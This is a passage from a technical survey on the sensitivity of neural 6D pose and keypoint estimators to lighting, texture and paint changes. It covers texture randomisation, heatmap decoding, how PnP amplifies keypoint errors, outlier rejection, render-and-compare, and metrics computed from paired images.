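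A network may stay somewhat sensitive even to the kinds of change that augmentation covers. *SEIS* (2026) measured invariance to changes such as shifts and rotations inside a classification network. Training on the same family of changes raised the invariance score in the deepest layer from about 0.28 to 0.41. *Understanding Learning Invariance in Deep Linear Networks* (2025) reports more encouraging results. It mentions an earlier finding that learned invariance deteriorates on new kinds of data, but in its own tests with two-layer networks and handwritten digits, the invariance was fairly robust. Invariance improved with more training data and was harder to learn in larger networks.

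These experiments changed geometry rather than light. *F2G-Pose* (2026) tested shifts in exposure, white balance and illumination on an estimator that combines pretrained image features with a depth camera. Accuracy changed little under small and moderate shifts but dropped more under heavy ones, such as 2.2 stops of exposure. A network outside its trained range would behave like this, but extreme exposure also destroys information, so part of the drop may be unavoidable. Noise in the depth measurements reduced accuracy more than any of the image changes did, which suggests that the estimator relied heavily on depth.

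### Why equally accurate networks can differ

Sometimes the training images don't determine which cue a network should use. Suppose the outline and the shading both give the exact orientation in every training image. Then the estimate

(1 − w) × outline + w × shading

has zero error for every value of w. The loss can't distinguish between these solutions, so the outcome depends on the random starting weights and the order of the images. If the lamp then moves and the shading cue is off by 10°, one training run might produce a network that shifts by 1° and another a network that shifts by 9°.

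*Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) uses the term underspecification for cases where models with similar accuracy on familiar data differ substantially on unfamiliar data. It often appears as variation between runs that differ only in their random seed, the number that fixes the random choices in training.

Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, measured this variation for small changes to pixels. They trained ten networks to recognise handwritten digits, changing only the seed. Accuracy averaged 99.5%, with a standard deviation of 0.057 percentage points. For each network, they then measured the share of test images for which a program could prove that no pixel change up to a fixed size would alter the answer. This share averaged 54.3%, with a standard deviation of 28.9 points between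 networks. In the eleven papers they surveyed on raising this share, the largest improvement was 9.85 points.

The digit result is partly due to the size of the change, 0.007, at which the spread was greatest. The average share fell from 81.6% to 22.3% as the allowed change grew from 0.006 to 0.008, so at 0.007 a small difference in tolerance between two networks produces a large difference in the count. On pictures of frost on Mars, the largest standard deviation was 11.8 points. Neither task involved pose or lighting, but the mechanism is general enough that we should measure the sensitivity of the network we intend to use. The same mechanism makes small improvements from a single training run hard to interpret.

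### Random textures as a test of the cause

If sensitivity comes from regularities in the training images, removing them should reduce it. Hönig, Thalhammer and colleagues (2024) tried this with industrial parts in *Shape-biased Texture Agnostic Representations for Improved Textureless and Metallic Object Detection*. They rendered 50,000 training images and, for each object in each scene, wrapped one of 1,226 textures, chosen at random, around its 3D surface. A plug might have a wood pattern in one scene and a brick pattern in the next, so no pattern was a reliable cue.

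They compared networks trained on these images with networks trained on the standard rendered images, which already gave each object a random flat colour, shininess and roughness. Both sets therefore varied each object's appearance, and the comparison is between random flat colours and random patterns.

The main tests used real photographs from T-LESS, a dataset of 30 plastic parts with almost no surface markings. Detection means drawing a box around each object. Its score, mean average precision (mAP), is higher when more objects are correctly identified and tightly boxed. The pose score is BOP's average recall (AR). For the pose rows, both versions used boxes from the same detector, which was trained on random colours.

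| Task on T-LESS | Network | Random colours | Random textures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification (% correct) | ResNet-50 | 63.2 | 87.3 |
| Detection, default augmentation (mAP) | Faster R-CNN | 20.2 | 70.1 |
| | RetinaNet | 23.1 | 69.5 |
| | YOLOx | 52.6 | 79.7 |
| Detection, tuned augmentation (mAP) | Faster R-CNN | 80.5 | 77.9 |
| | RetinaNet | 78.4 | 74.1 |
| | YOLOx | 80.2 | 80.6 |
| Pose (AR) | GDR-Net | 56.3 | 58.2 |
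| | Pix2Pose | 46.7 | 46.7 |

Classification improved by 24 percentage points, removing about two thirds of the errors. Geirhos and colleagues' style transfer, which repaints finished pictures without following the object's surface, reached 75.9%. Because the networks had the same design, the difference must come from the training images.

The detection results show that random textures and augmentation provide much of the same benefit. With default augmentation, random textures more than tripled the scores of two detectors. With augmentation tuned to the task, the benefit nearly vanished for YOLOx, and the other two detectors did slightly worse with random textures than with random colours. Textures were more useful for the 28 metal parts in another dataset, ITODD, where they raised YOLOx's score from 53.1 to 56.3 even with tuned augmentation. Reflections make a metal part look different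 in every position, and simple changes to brightness and colour reproduce them poorly.

With only five textures, YOLOx reached 94% of the score it achieved with all 1,226, and with a hundred it reached more than 99%. *SynthRender and I-AsSET* (2026), a study of detecting industrial objects, also found diminishing returns. In its dataset with random textures, the last increase in the number of images raised the score only from 94.9 to 95.1. Randomising lights and randomising textures each helped, but simulating how objects fall and come to rest helped most.

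Hönig and colleagues also altered the T-LESS test photographs and gave GDR-Net the true bounding boxes, so that detection errors could not affect the results. The version trained on random textures was more accurate under heavy image noise and strong brightness changes. Blur affected both versions about equally. These results are the most direct evidence in the paper that random textures make pose estimates less sensitive to appearance, but the photographs were altered digitally, so shadows and highlights did not move as they would under a real change in lighting.

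### Why the gain for pose was small

The gain was small partly because the baseline used random flat colours. A flat colour, unlike a printed label, doesn't show which way a part is facing, so replacing the colours with random patterns removed few surface cues to pose, although it probably made shading harder to use. A better test would train one network on an object with a fixed label and another on the same object with random labels, then test both on photographs of the object with a new label. We expect a larger difference between these two networks.

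The pose networks' standard training also includes strong augmentation, which often changes brightness and contrast and sometimes inverts the colours. The detection results suggest that random textures help less when it is used. In a separate test, Hönig and colleagues gave Pix2Pose the true boxes and reduced the probability of augmentation to a fifth. Random textures, which had made no difference before, then raised its score from 59.2 to 63.0. Because the boxes and the augmentation both changed, we can't say how much of the gain came from the weaker augmentation.

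Pix2Pose also benefited from better boxes. Its score rose from 46.7 to 50.1 when the boxes came from a detector that had also been trained on random textures, while GDR-Net's score barely changed, from 58.2 to 58.3. Each pose network handled only one object, so neither estimator could benefit from getting better at telling the parts apart, the skill measured by the classification test.

Some of the remaining errors have nothing to do with texture. T-LESS parts are highly symmetrical and have few distinctive points, and no training method can supply information that a photograph lacks. AR also measures accuracy, and a network's estimates can become much less sensitive to surface changes without scoring much better on a test set where the surfaces stay the same. Hönig and colleagues did not photograph the same part in the same position with two different surfaces, so the size of any such improvement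 is unknown.

We shouldn't read too much into the 1.9 points, since the paper reports one score per setting and no spread between runs. The experiment is strong evidence that training images determine how well a network recognises plain parts in real photographs. For pose, it supports a modest benefit, mostly under noise and strong brightness changes.

### Other training remedies

*One View, Many Worlds* (Geng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger gain from varied appearance. Its system builds a 3D model of an unfamiliar object from a single picture taken with a depth camera. A text-guided generator then produces variants of the model with different textures and styles, and the system renders these under random lighting to train a render-and-compare network further. This extra training raised AR on photographs of uncommon objects from 12.6 to 52.4. Extra training on the original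 3D model alone gave 11.4, so more images of a single appearance did not help.

The generator could also slightly change the shape, so the improvement may not come from texture alone. Shape variation would be especially useful here, because a model built from one picture includes a guess at the object's hidden side. The starting point was also far lower than in Hönig and colleagues' experiment, leaving much more room to improve.

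A consistency loss rewards invariance directly. It uses two images I and I′ with the same geometry and different appearance, and adds a penalty when the answers differ:

‖h(I) − y‖² + λ‖h(I) − h(I′)‖²

Here y is the true pose and λ sets the strength of the penalty. In the example with the outline and the shading, suppose each pair of images differs only by a lamp movement that shifts the shading cue by 10°. The best weight on the shading is then 4/(5 + 100λ). This is 0.8 at λ = 0, as before, 0.27 at λ = 0.1, and 0.04 at λ = 1, the same weight that random lamps produced. The penalty doesn't require the true pose, so it can also use photographs whose pose nobody has measured. It would be useless on its own, because a constant answer makes it zero.

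Xie, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Precision-Aware Illumination-Disentangled Vision Transformer for Spacecraft 6D Pose Estimation*, used consistency losses as one of several measures. Their network learned from synthetic images and faced laboratory images with strong shadows and highlights from a lamp that imitates the sun. They added the measures in stages and recorded the average rotation error on the sunlamp images:

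| Training | Rotation error |
|---|---|
| Basic network | 18.9° |
| Also predicts the spacecraft's silhouette | 15.8° |
| Also separates structure from lighting and gives unreliable patches less weight | 13.3° |
| Also uses consistency losses, altered image spectra and prediction of the lighting | 11.8° |

The final stage introduced several changes together, so the 1.5° improvement can't be attributed to the consistency losses alone. All the networks in this comparison used the same random seed. Separating structure from lighting may have contributed little by itself. In another test, on images with softer laboratory light, the error was 15.5° with features from the "structure" part and 15.9° with unseparated features. The silhouette task produced the largest single improvement, perhaps because an outline stays the same when the light moves across a surface.

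A more drastic approach is to give the keypoint network only a silhouette. Schmuker, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Texture- And Shape-Independent 3D Keypoint Estimation in Birds*, did this for pigeons filmed by four cameras. One network cuts each bird out of the picture, another predicts nine keypoints from the silhouette, and the system combines the four views into 3D positions. The researchers describe the accuracy as comparable to that of an earlier version that used the full image.

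That description relies on the root-mean-square error, which fell from 25.0 mm with full images to 21.1 mm with silhouettes. A few very large errors can dominate this measure because it squares every error. With silhouettes, the median error rose from 7.5 to 13.5 mm, and the share of keypoints placed to within 5% of the bird's size fell from 66% to 35%. The silhouettes seem to have prevented some very large errors while making the typical estimate clearly worse.

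Errors were largest where the outline is least informative. The median error was about 7 mm for points on the head and 21 mm for the tail. The system could also confuse left with right, because a silhouette often doesn't show which way the bird is facing. The network transferred poorly to most other birds. On 73 pictures of ravens, chosen because their postures resembled those of the pigeons, it placed 52% of keypoints to within 10% of the size of the bird's bounding box. On pictures of stock doves in all kinds of postures, it placed 26% that accurately.

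Even this system still depends partly on appearance, because the network that cuts out the bird works from the colour image. In outdoor scenes, replacing only that network reduced the median error from 25.3 to 21.5 mm, so the quality of the outline affects the keypoints. If poor light or dark plumage blurs the boundary between bird and background, both the outline and the keypoints will change. Schmuker and colleagues did not test the same posture under different light or with different plumage. They suggest adding the edges inside the silhouette to help tell left from right, which would also bring back some of the plumage pattern.

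## How a small change in the network's features becomes an error in pose

When new paint or a new lamp changes an image, the network's features, the numbers it computes internally, change too. The effect on the estimated pose depends on the calculations that follow. In a keypoint pipeline, the network turns its features into one heatmap per keypoint, a decoding rule extracts a position from each heatmap, and PnP fits a pose to the positions. Each step can shrink or amplify the change.

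### Reading a position from a heatmap

Researchers usually train a heatmap network using a target heatmap for each keypoint, with a small Gaussian blob at the keypoint's true position. The loss compares the predicted and target heatmaps cell by cell. Heatmaps tend to be coarser than the input images. *Bias-Compensated Integral Regression for Human Pose Estimation* (Gu, Yang and colleagues, 2023) gives a typical reduction factor of 4, so one cell covers 4 × 4 pixels.

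The simplest decoding rule, argmax, picks the cell with the highest score. Soft-argmax instead converts the scores into probabilities and averages the positions. If hₚ is the score at position p, the estimate is

Σₚ p · exp(βhₚ) / Σₚ exp(βhₚ)

where a larger β gives more weight to the highest scores. Nibali, He and colleagues (2018), in *Numerical Coordinate Regression with Convolutional Neural Networks*, introduced a very similar layer called DSNT (differentiable spatial to numerical transform), which averages any heatmap whose scores are non-negative and add up to one. An average changes smoothly with the scores, so training can penalise the error in position directly. It can also fall between cells, which matters most on coarse heatmaps. With one network design, DSNT outperformed training on target heatmaps by 90.5% when the heatmaps had 7 × 7 cells, but by only 2.0% when they had 56 ×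 56.

Luo and colleagues prove that argmax and DSNT give the same position if the heatmap has a single symmetric peak. They give different positions when a change of appearance creates a second peak. Suppose a heatmap has one column per image pixel and the keypoint is at column 50. A new highlight then produces an equally narrow peak at column 90, and we brighten the highlight step by step:

| Probability at column 90 | Average | Argmax |
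|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50 | 50 |
| 10% | 54 | 50 |
| 20% | 58 | 50 |
| 49% | 69.6 | 50 |
| 51% | 70.4 | 90 |

The average drifts from the start. Argmax stays exactly right until the second peak becomes the higher one, and then it jumps 40 pixels.

Drift and argmax jumps need different tests. A few small lighting changes will reveal drift, because each one moves the estimate a little. The same changes may not trigger a jump, even when the second peak is almost as high as the first. To test for jumps, we need to try many appearances and count the large shifts, or record the gap between the two highest peaks. The average shift can hide rare jumps. If one lamp in a hundred causes the 40-pixel jump and the others have no effect, the average is only 0.4 pixels.

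Nibali and colleagues acknowledge that stray peaks could spoil an average, but they argue that the network learns to avoid them because they increase the loss. This argument covers only the appearances in the training set, and even there, some stray peaks don't increase the loss. Yang and Yeh (2025), in *Heatmap Regression without Soft-Argmax for Facial Landmark Detection*, describe a keypoint at position 2 and a heatmap with equal peaks at 0 and 4. The average is 2, so the loss is zero and training does not push the network to remove either peak. If a new lamp changes the weights to 60% at 0 and 40% at 4, the average moves to 1.6.

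The average can also shift when the heatmap has only one peak. Soft-argmax gives every cell some probability, even where the score is zero, and Gu and colleagues show that this pulls the estimate towards the centre of the heatmap. Suppose a heatmap of 64 × 48 cells has one cell with βh = 12 and zero everywhere else. The other 3,071 cells receive 1.9% of the probability. If low contrast reduces the peak to 10, argmax still picks the same cell, but the other cells now receive 12%. For a keypoint 20 cells from the centre, the soft-argmax shift grows from 0.4 to 2.4 cells, which adds about 8 pixels of error in the image.

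Trained networks partly avoid this by producing very concentrated heatmaps. Gu and colleagues also derive a correction that subtracts the pull. In their experiments, averaging was more accurate than argmax on hard images, with hidden joints or low resolution, but less accurate on easy ones. They did not vary the lighting, so it's unclear which method is more accurate when the lighting changes.

The choice can also be made after training. *A Multi-rater Comparative Study of Automatic Target Localization Methods* (2022), which locates targets for brain surgery, trained a network with DSNT but used argmax for the final answer because it was slightly more reliable on validation data. Computing both takes almost no extra time, and a difference of several pixels between them would be a sign that the heatmap has a second peak or that its main peak is weak.

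### Jumps between similar parts

The second peak often lies on a part that resembles the correct one. *Benchmarking and Error Diagnosis in Multi-Instance Pose Estimation* (2017) sorts pose errors into jitter (a small error near the correct place), misses, inversions (confusing similar parts of one person, such as the left and right knees) and swaps between people. Inversions were common in the legs, which often hide each other and have few features that distinguish left from right. Jitter was the most frequent error, but correcting it raised the benchmark score less than correcting any of the others.

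Mirror symmetry alone need not cause swaps. *Estimating 6D Pose From Localizing Designated Surface Keypoints* (2018) reports that its network learned to tell left from right on mirror-symmetric objects without special treatment. If we can see an airliner's nose and its upper side, we know which wing is the left one. The network had more trouble with objects that look the same after a rotation. Apart from a logo at one end, a box can look the same after half a turn, so the logo may be the only thing that makes the peak at the correct corner higher than the peak at the opposite corner. If the logo fades or someone paints over it, argmax can jump to the opposite corner.

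Networks trained to predict a single position may put the keypoint between the two candidates instead. *SyMFM6D* (2023) shows this for an earlier network, FFB6D, on a clamp with a rotational symmetry. The predicted keypoints lay near the symmetry axis, probably because that position minimises the average loss when several answers are equally valid.

The keypoints also have to be consistent with one another. *Handling Object Symmetries in CNN-based Pose Estimation* (2020) points out that each predicted point on a symmetric object may be valid by itself, but only a consistent choice across all of them gives a correct pose. If only half of the box's corners jump, no pose fits them all. *6D Object Pose Estimation using Keypoints and Part Affinity Fields* (2021) addresses this by adding a network output that indicates which candidate keypoints belong together. When the system used only the highest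 point of each heatmap, it could not recover from a wrong peak, and accuracy fell for almost every object.

### How PnP converts keypoint errors into pose errors

With ξ for the six pose numbers, v for all the detected keypoint coordinates and π(ξ) for the projected ones, the sum of squares that PnP minimises becomes

E(ξ, v) = ½‖v − π(ξ)‖²

where the factor ½ only simplifies the derivatives. At the minimum, the slope of E with respect to ξ is zero. If the keypoints move by a small amount δv, the pose has to move by an amount δξ that makes the slope zero again:

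E_ξξ δξ + E_ξv δv = 0

The subscripts stand for second derivatives. Solving for δξ gives

δξ = M δv, where M = −E_ξξ⁻¹ E_ξv

Luo and colleagues obtain M from this kind of sensitivity analysis and use it to convert a limit on pose error into limits for the keypoints. For their airliner with 23 keypoints, M has 6 rows and 46 columns. Each entry is the change in one pose number per pixel of error in one keypoint coordinate.

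Let H be the matrix of derivatives of π, which describes how far each keypoint coordinate moves when each pose number changes. If the keypoints fit the pose closely, M is approximately (HᵀH)⁻¹Hᵀ. So if a pose number hardly moves the keypoints, a small keypoint error can change that number a lot. *Probabilistic Parameter Estimators and Calibration Metrics for Pose Estimation from Image Features* (Valentin, Katz and colleagues, 2024) uses the weighted version (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀW to estimate an aircraft's position from the corners of a runway. W gives more weight to keypoints with smaller expected errors.

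Depth is the simplest example. An object of width S at distance Z appears s pixels wide, so its distance is

Z = fS/s

where f is the focal length in pixels. A small error δs in the apparent width changes the distance by about −Z²δs/(fS). For f = 1000 pixels and S = 0.2 m, an error of one pixel costs 2 cm at 2 metres and 50 cm at 10 metres.

Now put one keypoint at each end of the object and give them horizontal errors e₁ and e₂. The average of the two errors moves the object sideways by Z(e₁ + e₂)/(2f), and their difference e₂ − e₁ changes the apparent width and therefore the depth. Opposite vertical errors make the object appear to roll:

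| Keypoint error | Effect at 2 m | Effect at 10 m |
|---|---|---|
| Both ends 1 pixel to the right | 2 mm sideways | 1 cm sideways |
| Apparent width wrong by 1 pixel | 2 cm in depth | 50 cm in depth |
| One end ½ pixel high, the other ½ pixel low | 0.6° of roll | 2.9° of roll |

At 10 metres, an error that pulls the keypoints apart produces a position error 50 times as large as one that shifts them all in the same direction. A shared shift also changes the estimated orientation by about 0.06° per pixel, because the object appears to lie in a different direction from the camera.

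Tilt can be even more sensitive. When a square plate facing the camera turns, its apparent width is proportional to the cosine of the angle. If the plate faces the camera and measures 100 pixels across, but its width appears one pixel too small and its height correct, the best fit is a turn of about 8°, since cos 8° ≈ 0.99.

### Where the linear map fails

M describes the effect of very small errors. At 10 metres, the object in the depth example is 20 pixels wide. For a 4-pixel error in that width, the linear formula gives a distance error of 2 metres either way. The true errors are 2.5 metres if the width is too small and 1.7 metres if it is too large.

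Luo and colleagues tested the map in a simulation. They used it to calculate how far each keypoint could move without pushing the pose past set limits, then moved every keypoint to the edge of its range in a random direction. When the rotation limit was 5° per axis, every pose stayed within the limits. At 20°, 1.2% of the poses exceeded them, which could not have happened if the map were exact. Random directions are also a mild test, because most of the errors partly cancel.

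Some arrangements of keypoints can turn even small keypoint errors into large pose errors. If the keypoints all lie close to one line, turning the object about that line hardly moves them, so HᵀH is nearly singular and some entries of M become huge. A similar problem occurs with the plate facing the camera. Seen from far away, its width doesn't change to first order as it starts to turn, so M has no finite value for the tilt. The actual error of 8° is finite but large. Valentin and colleagues note that position estimates from runway corners become very sensitive when the aircraft is low. They can usually solve the problem for approach angles of at least 1°.

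PnP can also have several local minima, which are poses that fit better than all nearby poses. M describes movement within one minimum but doesn't predict a jump to another. The distant plate that could be tilted 20° to the left or to the right, for example, has two almost equally good poses, and a small keypoint error can change which one PnP returns. *Adding Another Dimension to Image-based Animal Detection* (2026) reports such flips when fitting 3D models to animals. Small keypoint errors sometimes mirrored the animal's depth or placed it behind the camera. Keypoint drift can therefore make the pose jump even if each heatmap has only one peak.

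### Errors that the keypoints share

PnP combines many keypoints, so we might expect their errors to average out. They do if the errors are independent. Suppose each of 23 keypoints has a horizontal error with a standard deviation of 1 pixel. The standard deviation of their average is 1/√23 ≈ 0.21 pixels. If every pair of errors has correlation ρ, it is instead

√(ρ + (1 − ρ)/23)

With ρ = 0.7, this is 0.84 pixels, and even a thousand keypoints would not reduce it noticeably.

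We should expect a change of appearance to produce correlated errors, because the same lamp lights the whole object and one network computes all the heatmaps from shared features. A lamp on the left might move several predicted edges towards the shadowed side, which would shift the object's estimated position sideways. Overexposure makes bright areas spread, so it could move the predicted edges of a white object outwards. If each end of the 20-pixel object moved out by half a pixel, the object would seem about 50 cm too close. These two errors are correlated but opposite in direction, and they affect distance, the most sensitive pose parameter.

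Valentin and colleagues found that errors at different runway corners were sometimes correlated in real measurements, though they don't say why. In simulations with correlated errors, estimators that assumed independence understated the uncertainty in the pose. Accounting for the correlation fixed this, but that requires knowing the correlation, which may change with the lamp. *Generalized Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Perspective-n-Point Problem* (2024) presents a solver that estimates the noise along with the pose but still assumes that errors at different points are uncorrelated.

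Averaging over time has the same weakness. On a real runway approach, Valentin and colleagues used measurements at least a second apart, long enough for the correlation between successive errors to fall below a third of its maximum. A robot looking at a motionless part under a fixed lamp could wait much longer and still not get an independent error.

The fit itself may give no sign of trouble. Bruvik, Valentin and colleagues (2026), in *Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation*, split any set of keypoint errors into two parts. In the notation used here, PnP absorbs the part HMδv into the pose, and only

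δv − HMδv

remains as the residual, the mismatch between the detected keypoints and the fitted pose. If the errors look exactly like a change of pose, the residual is zero. The overexposed object is an example, because its keypoints fit a closer object perfectly.

More keypoints help reveal independent errors. The pose can absorb six independent patterns of error, and four keypoints have eight coordinates, so the pose absorbs on average 6/8 of the squared error if the errors are independent and equally large. With 23 keypoints, it absorbs only 6/46, or 13%. But an error that shifts or enlarges the whole pattern goes almost entirely into the pose, however many keypoints there are. For verification, it therefore makes sense to limit the errors jointly, as Luo and Liu (2026) do in *From Decoupled to Coupled*.

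### What outlier rejection can repair

RANSAC, a standard method for dealing with bad keypoints, picks a few keypoints at random, computes a pose from them, and counts how many of the others lie within a set distance of where that pose would put them. It repeats this many times, keeps the pose with the highest count, and usually refits it to all the keypoints within that distance.

This works well for isolated jumps. If 3 of 23 keypoints have jumped by 40 pixels, a random draw of four contains only good keypoints 55% of the time. The chance that ten draws all include a bad one is less than 1 in 2,000. Any draw without a bad keypoint should give a pose that fits the 20 good keypoints.

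RANSAC can't correct an error that is consistent across the keypoints. If the estimate for every corner of the box with the faded logo jumps to the opposite corner, the estimates all fit a pose that is wrong by 180°. A drift shared by all the keypoints also passes the test, because they fit the shifted pose. Bruvik and colleagues give a related limit, that faults can be detected only if the correct keypoints are enough to determine the pose by themselves. With only the four corners of a runway, a fault in one corner is detectable in principle, but simultaneous faults in two are not.

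Rejecting keypoints can also make the depth estimate less accurate. If a shadow falls across one end of an object and RANSAC discards the keypoints there, the remaining keypoints may span only half the object's length. Halving S in the depth formula doubles the depth error per pixel of image error.

A gentler alternative is to give doubtful keypoints less weight. *RaCo* (2026) trains a network to predict each keypoint's uncertainty in each direction, which is large in areas with little texture. *From Keypoints to Predictive Distributions* (2026) uses such predictions as weights in PnP for runway keypoints. This helps when the predicted uncertainty grows with the error, but not when a new pattern moves the peak and leaves it just as sharp.

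*From Keypoints to Predictive Distributions* also describes a version that takes the aircraft's orientation from another instrument. PnP then solves only for position, which it can do with as few as two keypoints. An error in the apparent width of the runway can still change the estimated distance, but PnP can no longer fit that error by changing the tilt.

Occasional large errors also make it harder to predict how uncertain the pose is. Valentin and colleagues drew simulated errors from a narrow distribution three quarters of the time and from one three times as wide the rest of the time. The linear method, which assumes Gaussian errors, was poorly calibrated, while a slower method that used the true error distribution remained well calibrated. Jumps between heatmap peaks would produce a much more extreme mixture.

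### Direct regression

A network that outputs the pose numbers directly has no keypoints to compare with a fitted pose, so it has no residual. If a new lamp rotates the estimated pose by 15°, the output is still a valid pose, and nothing in it reveals the error. To detect the error, we would need another step, such as drawing the object in the estimated pose and comparing the drawing with the photograph.

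A pose estimated by regression can also drift, in the same way as the averaged heatmap. *Pose Estimation of Specific Rigid Objects* (2021) notes that regression methods usually assume a pose distribution with a single peak, which is wrong for ambiguous views. Suppose an image fits a turn of 20° to the left or to the right equally well. A network trained to minimise squared error will output 0°, which is wrong in both cases. If a change in shading makes the right turn 70% likely, the output becomes 0.7 × 20° − 0.3 × 20° = 8° to the right.

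*EPro-PnP* (2022) predicts a distribution over poses instead. The distribution had several peaks for symmetric objects such as traffic cones and barriers, and for pedestrians whose orientation was unclear, so a user could see that the answer was ambiguous. The method still uses PnP, but it trains the network on the final pose. When the network was trained from scratch, its predicted surface points looked badly disordered, yet its pose accuracy was 79.46, close to the 79.96 of an established method. So even when a network has a geometric stage, its intermediate points can be hard to interpret or check.

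### Render-and-compare

In render-and-compare, the appearance stored with the 3D model directly affects how well each candidate pose scores. Suppose the model shows a light plate with brightness 200 against a background of 180, and the score is the sum of squared brightness differences along one row of pixels. The plate is 100 pixels wide, and someone has painted the real one dark, with brightness 50. In the true pose, the mismatch is

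100 × (50 − 200)² = 2,250,000

If we draw the plate somewhere else on the background, so that it doesn't overlap the real one, the mismatch is

100 × (50 − 180)² + 100 × (180 − 200)² = 1,730,000

The lower number is the better score, so the true pose loses to one that misses the object completely.

A comparison that ignores overall brightness and contrast could avoid this failure, but not one caused by a changed pattern. For example, the model and the real plate might have the same light colour and a black stripe 10 pixels wide, with the real stripe 6 pixels further to the right. In the true pose, 12 pixels differ by 200, so the squared differences add up to 480,000. If we move the drawing 6 pixels to the right, the stripes match and only 12 pixels at the plate's edges differ, by 20 each, for a total of 4,800. Because the stripe has ten times the contrast of the outline, the best match is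 6 pixels off, or 12 mm at 2 metres with the camera from the depth example.

Most modern systems compare learned features rather than raw brightness, so these numbers exaggerate the problem. Learned features can tolerate some changes in paint, depending on their training, but a strong pattern in the wrong place can still make the wrong pose match better. A method that ranks separate candidates may then jump from one candidate to another, while a method that adjusts a single pose step by step may drift towards the misplaced pattern.

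Render-and-compare provides a final mismatch to check, but this mismatch is harder to interpret than the residual in PnP because a large value could mean either that the pose is wrong or that the object has new paint. A robot that rejects every pose whose mismatch exceeds a fixed threshold may reject the correct pose of a repainted part every time.

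## How to measure sensitivity to appearance

To measure how far lighting or paint moves the estimated pose, we have to change the appearance, keep the geometry fixed and compare the estimates. Neither the residual in PnP nor the final mismatch in render-and-compare shows this shift.

An average score on a varied test set can't replace this comparison. Suppose a test set has bright pictures of parts 1 metre away and dim pictures of parts 2 metres away, and a network's error is always 1% of the distance. Its average error is 1 cm in the bright pictures and 2 cm in the dim ones, even though the lighting has no effect. An average can also hide a real effect. If a lamp on the left puts every estimate 4 mm too far left and a lamp on the right puts every estimate 4 mm too far right, switching lamps moves each estimate by 8 mm but leaves the average error at 4 mm.

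### Pairs of images with the same geometry

A paired design avoids the first problem. For each case, we produce two or more images with the same geometry s and change one factor of the appearance a, such as the lamp's position. Anything else that makes a case easy or hard, such as distance or viewpoint, is then the same across these images. To avoid the second problem, we also have to compare the estimates themselves, not just their errors.

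Pairing also reduces the number of pictures needed. Suppose errors vary between scenes with a standard deviation of 10 mm, mostly because some viewpoints are harder than others. A new lamp adds 1 mm of error on average, with a standard deviation of 2 mm between scenes. To measure that average with a standard error of 0.5 mm, we need about 800 scenes per lamp if each lamp gets different scenes, since 10 × √(2/800) = 0.5. Using the same scenes under both lamps, we need only 16, since 2/√16 = 0.5.

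One way to get pairs is to photograph a real object twice. Lamps and camera settings are easy to change without disturbing the scene, and Han and colleagues changed both in their darkroom for SenseShift6D. *Towards Co Evaluation of Cameras HDR and Algorithms for Industrial Grade 6DoF* (Kalra, 2024) describes a larger collection with 2,300 arrangements of 20 industrial parts, each photographed at four exposures and in three lighting conditions. The lighting ranges from 100 lux, about as bright as a dim corridor, to 100,000 lux, about as bright as direct sunlight. *Matching in the Dark* (2021) uses 48 exposure settings for every scene.

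Changing the surface of a real object is harder. Someone usually has to replace the object with a repainted one, and if the replacement sits half a millimetre from the old position, even a perfect estimator will seem to have a sensitivity of half a millimetre. Two copies of a part can also differ slightly in shape.

Rendering solves this problem, because a graphics program can change the paint without changing any coordinates. But a test can still change two things at once. *Illumination-Invariant Active Camera Relocalization for Fine-Grained Change Detection in the Wild* (2022) describes a virtual scene with 13 lighting directions and 13 intensities, where the intensity depends on the lamp's distance from the scene. Moving a nearby lamp also changes the angle of its light and the shape of the shadows. The program may also simplify reflections or camera noise, so a network may respond differently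 to real photographs.

Image generators, which produce a picture from a text description, make it easy to vary things that are laborious to model, such as clothes and weather. But a generator may not reproduce the requested pose exactly. If we request the same pose with a different shirt, the person in the new picture may hold an arm a little higher, and we can't tell whether the estimate changed because of the shirt or the arm.

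### What to compute from the pairs

Let x₀ be the estimate for a base image, x₁ to x_N the estimates after N changes of appearance, and y the true value. Let d be the distance between two values, in centimetres or degrees. Self-consistency compares the estimates with the base estimate:

average movement = (1/N) Σᵢ d(xᵢ, x₀)

The smaller this number, the more self-consistent the estimator. Like the consistency loss used in training, the formula doesn't need the true value y.

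Accuracy stability uses only the errors, eᵢ = d(xᵢ, y). If ē is their average over all N + 1 images, the instability is their standard deviation:

instability = √( (1/N) Σᵢ (eᵢ − ē)² )

Suppose an object is 100 cm away and an estimator puts it at 95 cm under one lamp and 105 cm under another. The estimates differ by 10 cm, but both have an absolute error of 5 cm, so instability measured as the change in absolute error is zero.

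The triangle inequality connects the two measures:

|eᵢ − e₀| ≤ d(xᵢ, x₀) ≤ eᵢ + e₀

The left side means that if the answers never move, the accuracy is stable too. The reverse doesn't hold, as the example shows. The right side means that a very accurate estimator's answers can't move far. Accuracy stability is still useful when the geometry changes along with the appearance, because the correct answers then differ and self-consistency is no longer a sensible measure.

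With several appearances and a known truth, we can also separate the error they share from the error that varies between them. Write m for the average estimate. Then

mean squared error = (m − y)² + (1/n) Σᵢ (xᵢ − m)²

where n is the number of images. The first term is the squared bias and the second is the variance over appearances. Suppose we put four textures on an object 98 cm away and get estimates of 98, 101, 104 and 97 cm. Their average is 100 cm, so the bias is 2 cm and its square is 4. The deviations from the average are −2, 1, 4 and −3 cm, which give a variance of 30/4 = 7.5. The sum is 11.5, the same as the average of the squared errors 0, 9, 36 and 1.

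In this example, about two thirds of the squared error comes from texture. Making the estimator ignore texture could remove that part of the error (7.5) but might leave the bias, which would need a different fix, such as better camera calibration. The bias also depends on which textures are used, since adding a fifth might shift the average.

Self-consistency depends on which image is used as the base. In the same example, the other estimates lie an average of 3.3 cm from the base if it is the second texture (101 cm), and 5.3 cm if it is the third (104 cm). Comparing every pair avoids this arbitrary choice. Half the mean squared difference over all ordered pairs, including each image paired with itself, is again the variance, 7.5.

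Pairwise comparison is also convenient for orientations, because the angle between two orientations can be computed without an average. Headings of 359° and 1° are 2° apart, but their ordinary average is 180°, so we can't simply compute the mean m. For a symmetric object, the distance d should be the smallest angle over all equivalent orientations. Otherwise, a plain tin can will appear to turn even when the estimates are correct.

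The last measure counts failures. If eᵢ is the error in case i before the change and eᵢ′ the error after it, the share of degraded cases is

(1/n) Σᵢ [eᵢ′ > eᵢ + τ]

where the bracket is 1 if the inequality holds and 0 otherwise, and n is now the number of cases. The threshold τ should be the smallest increase that would matter in practice. This measure picks up occasional large failures that an average dilutes, but it ignores improvements and everything below the threshold.

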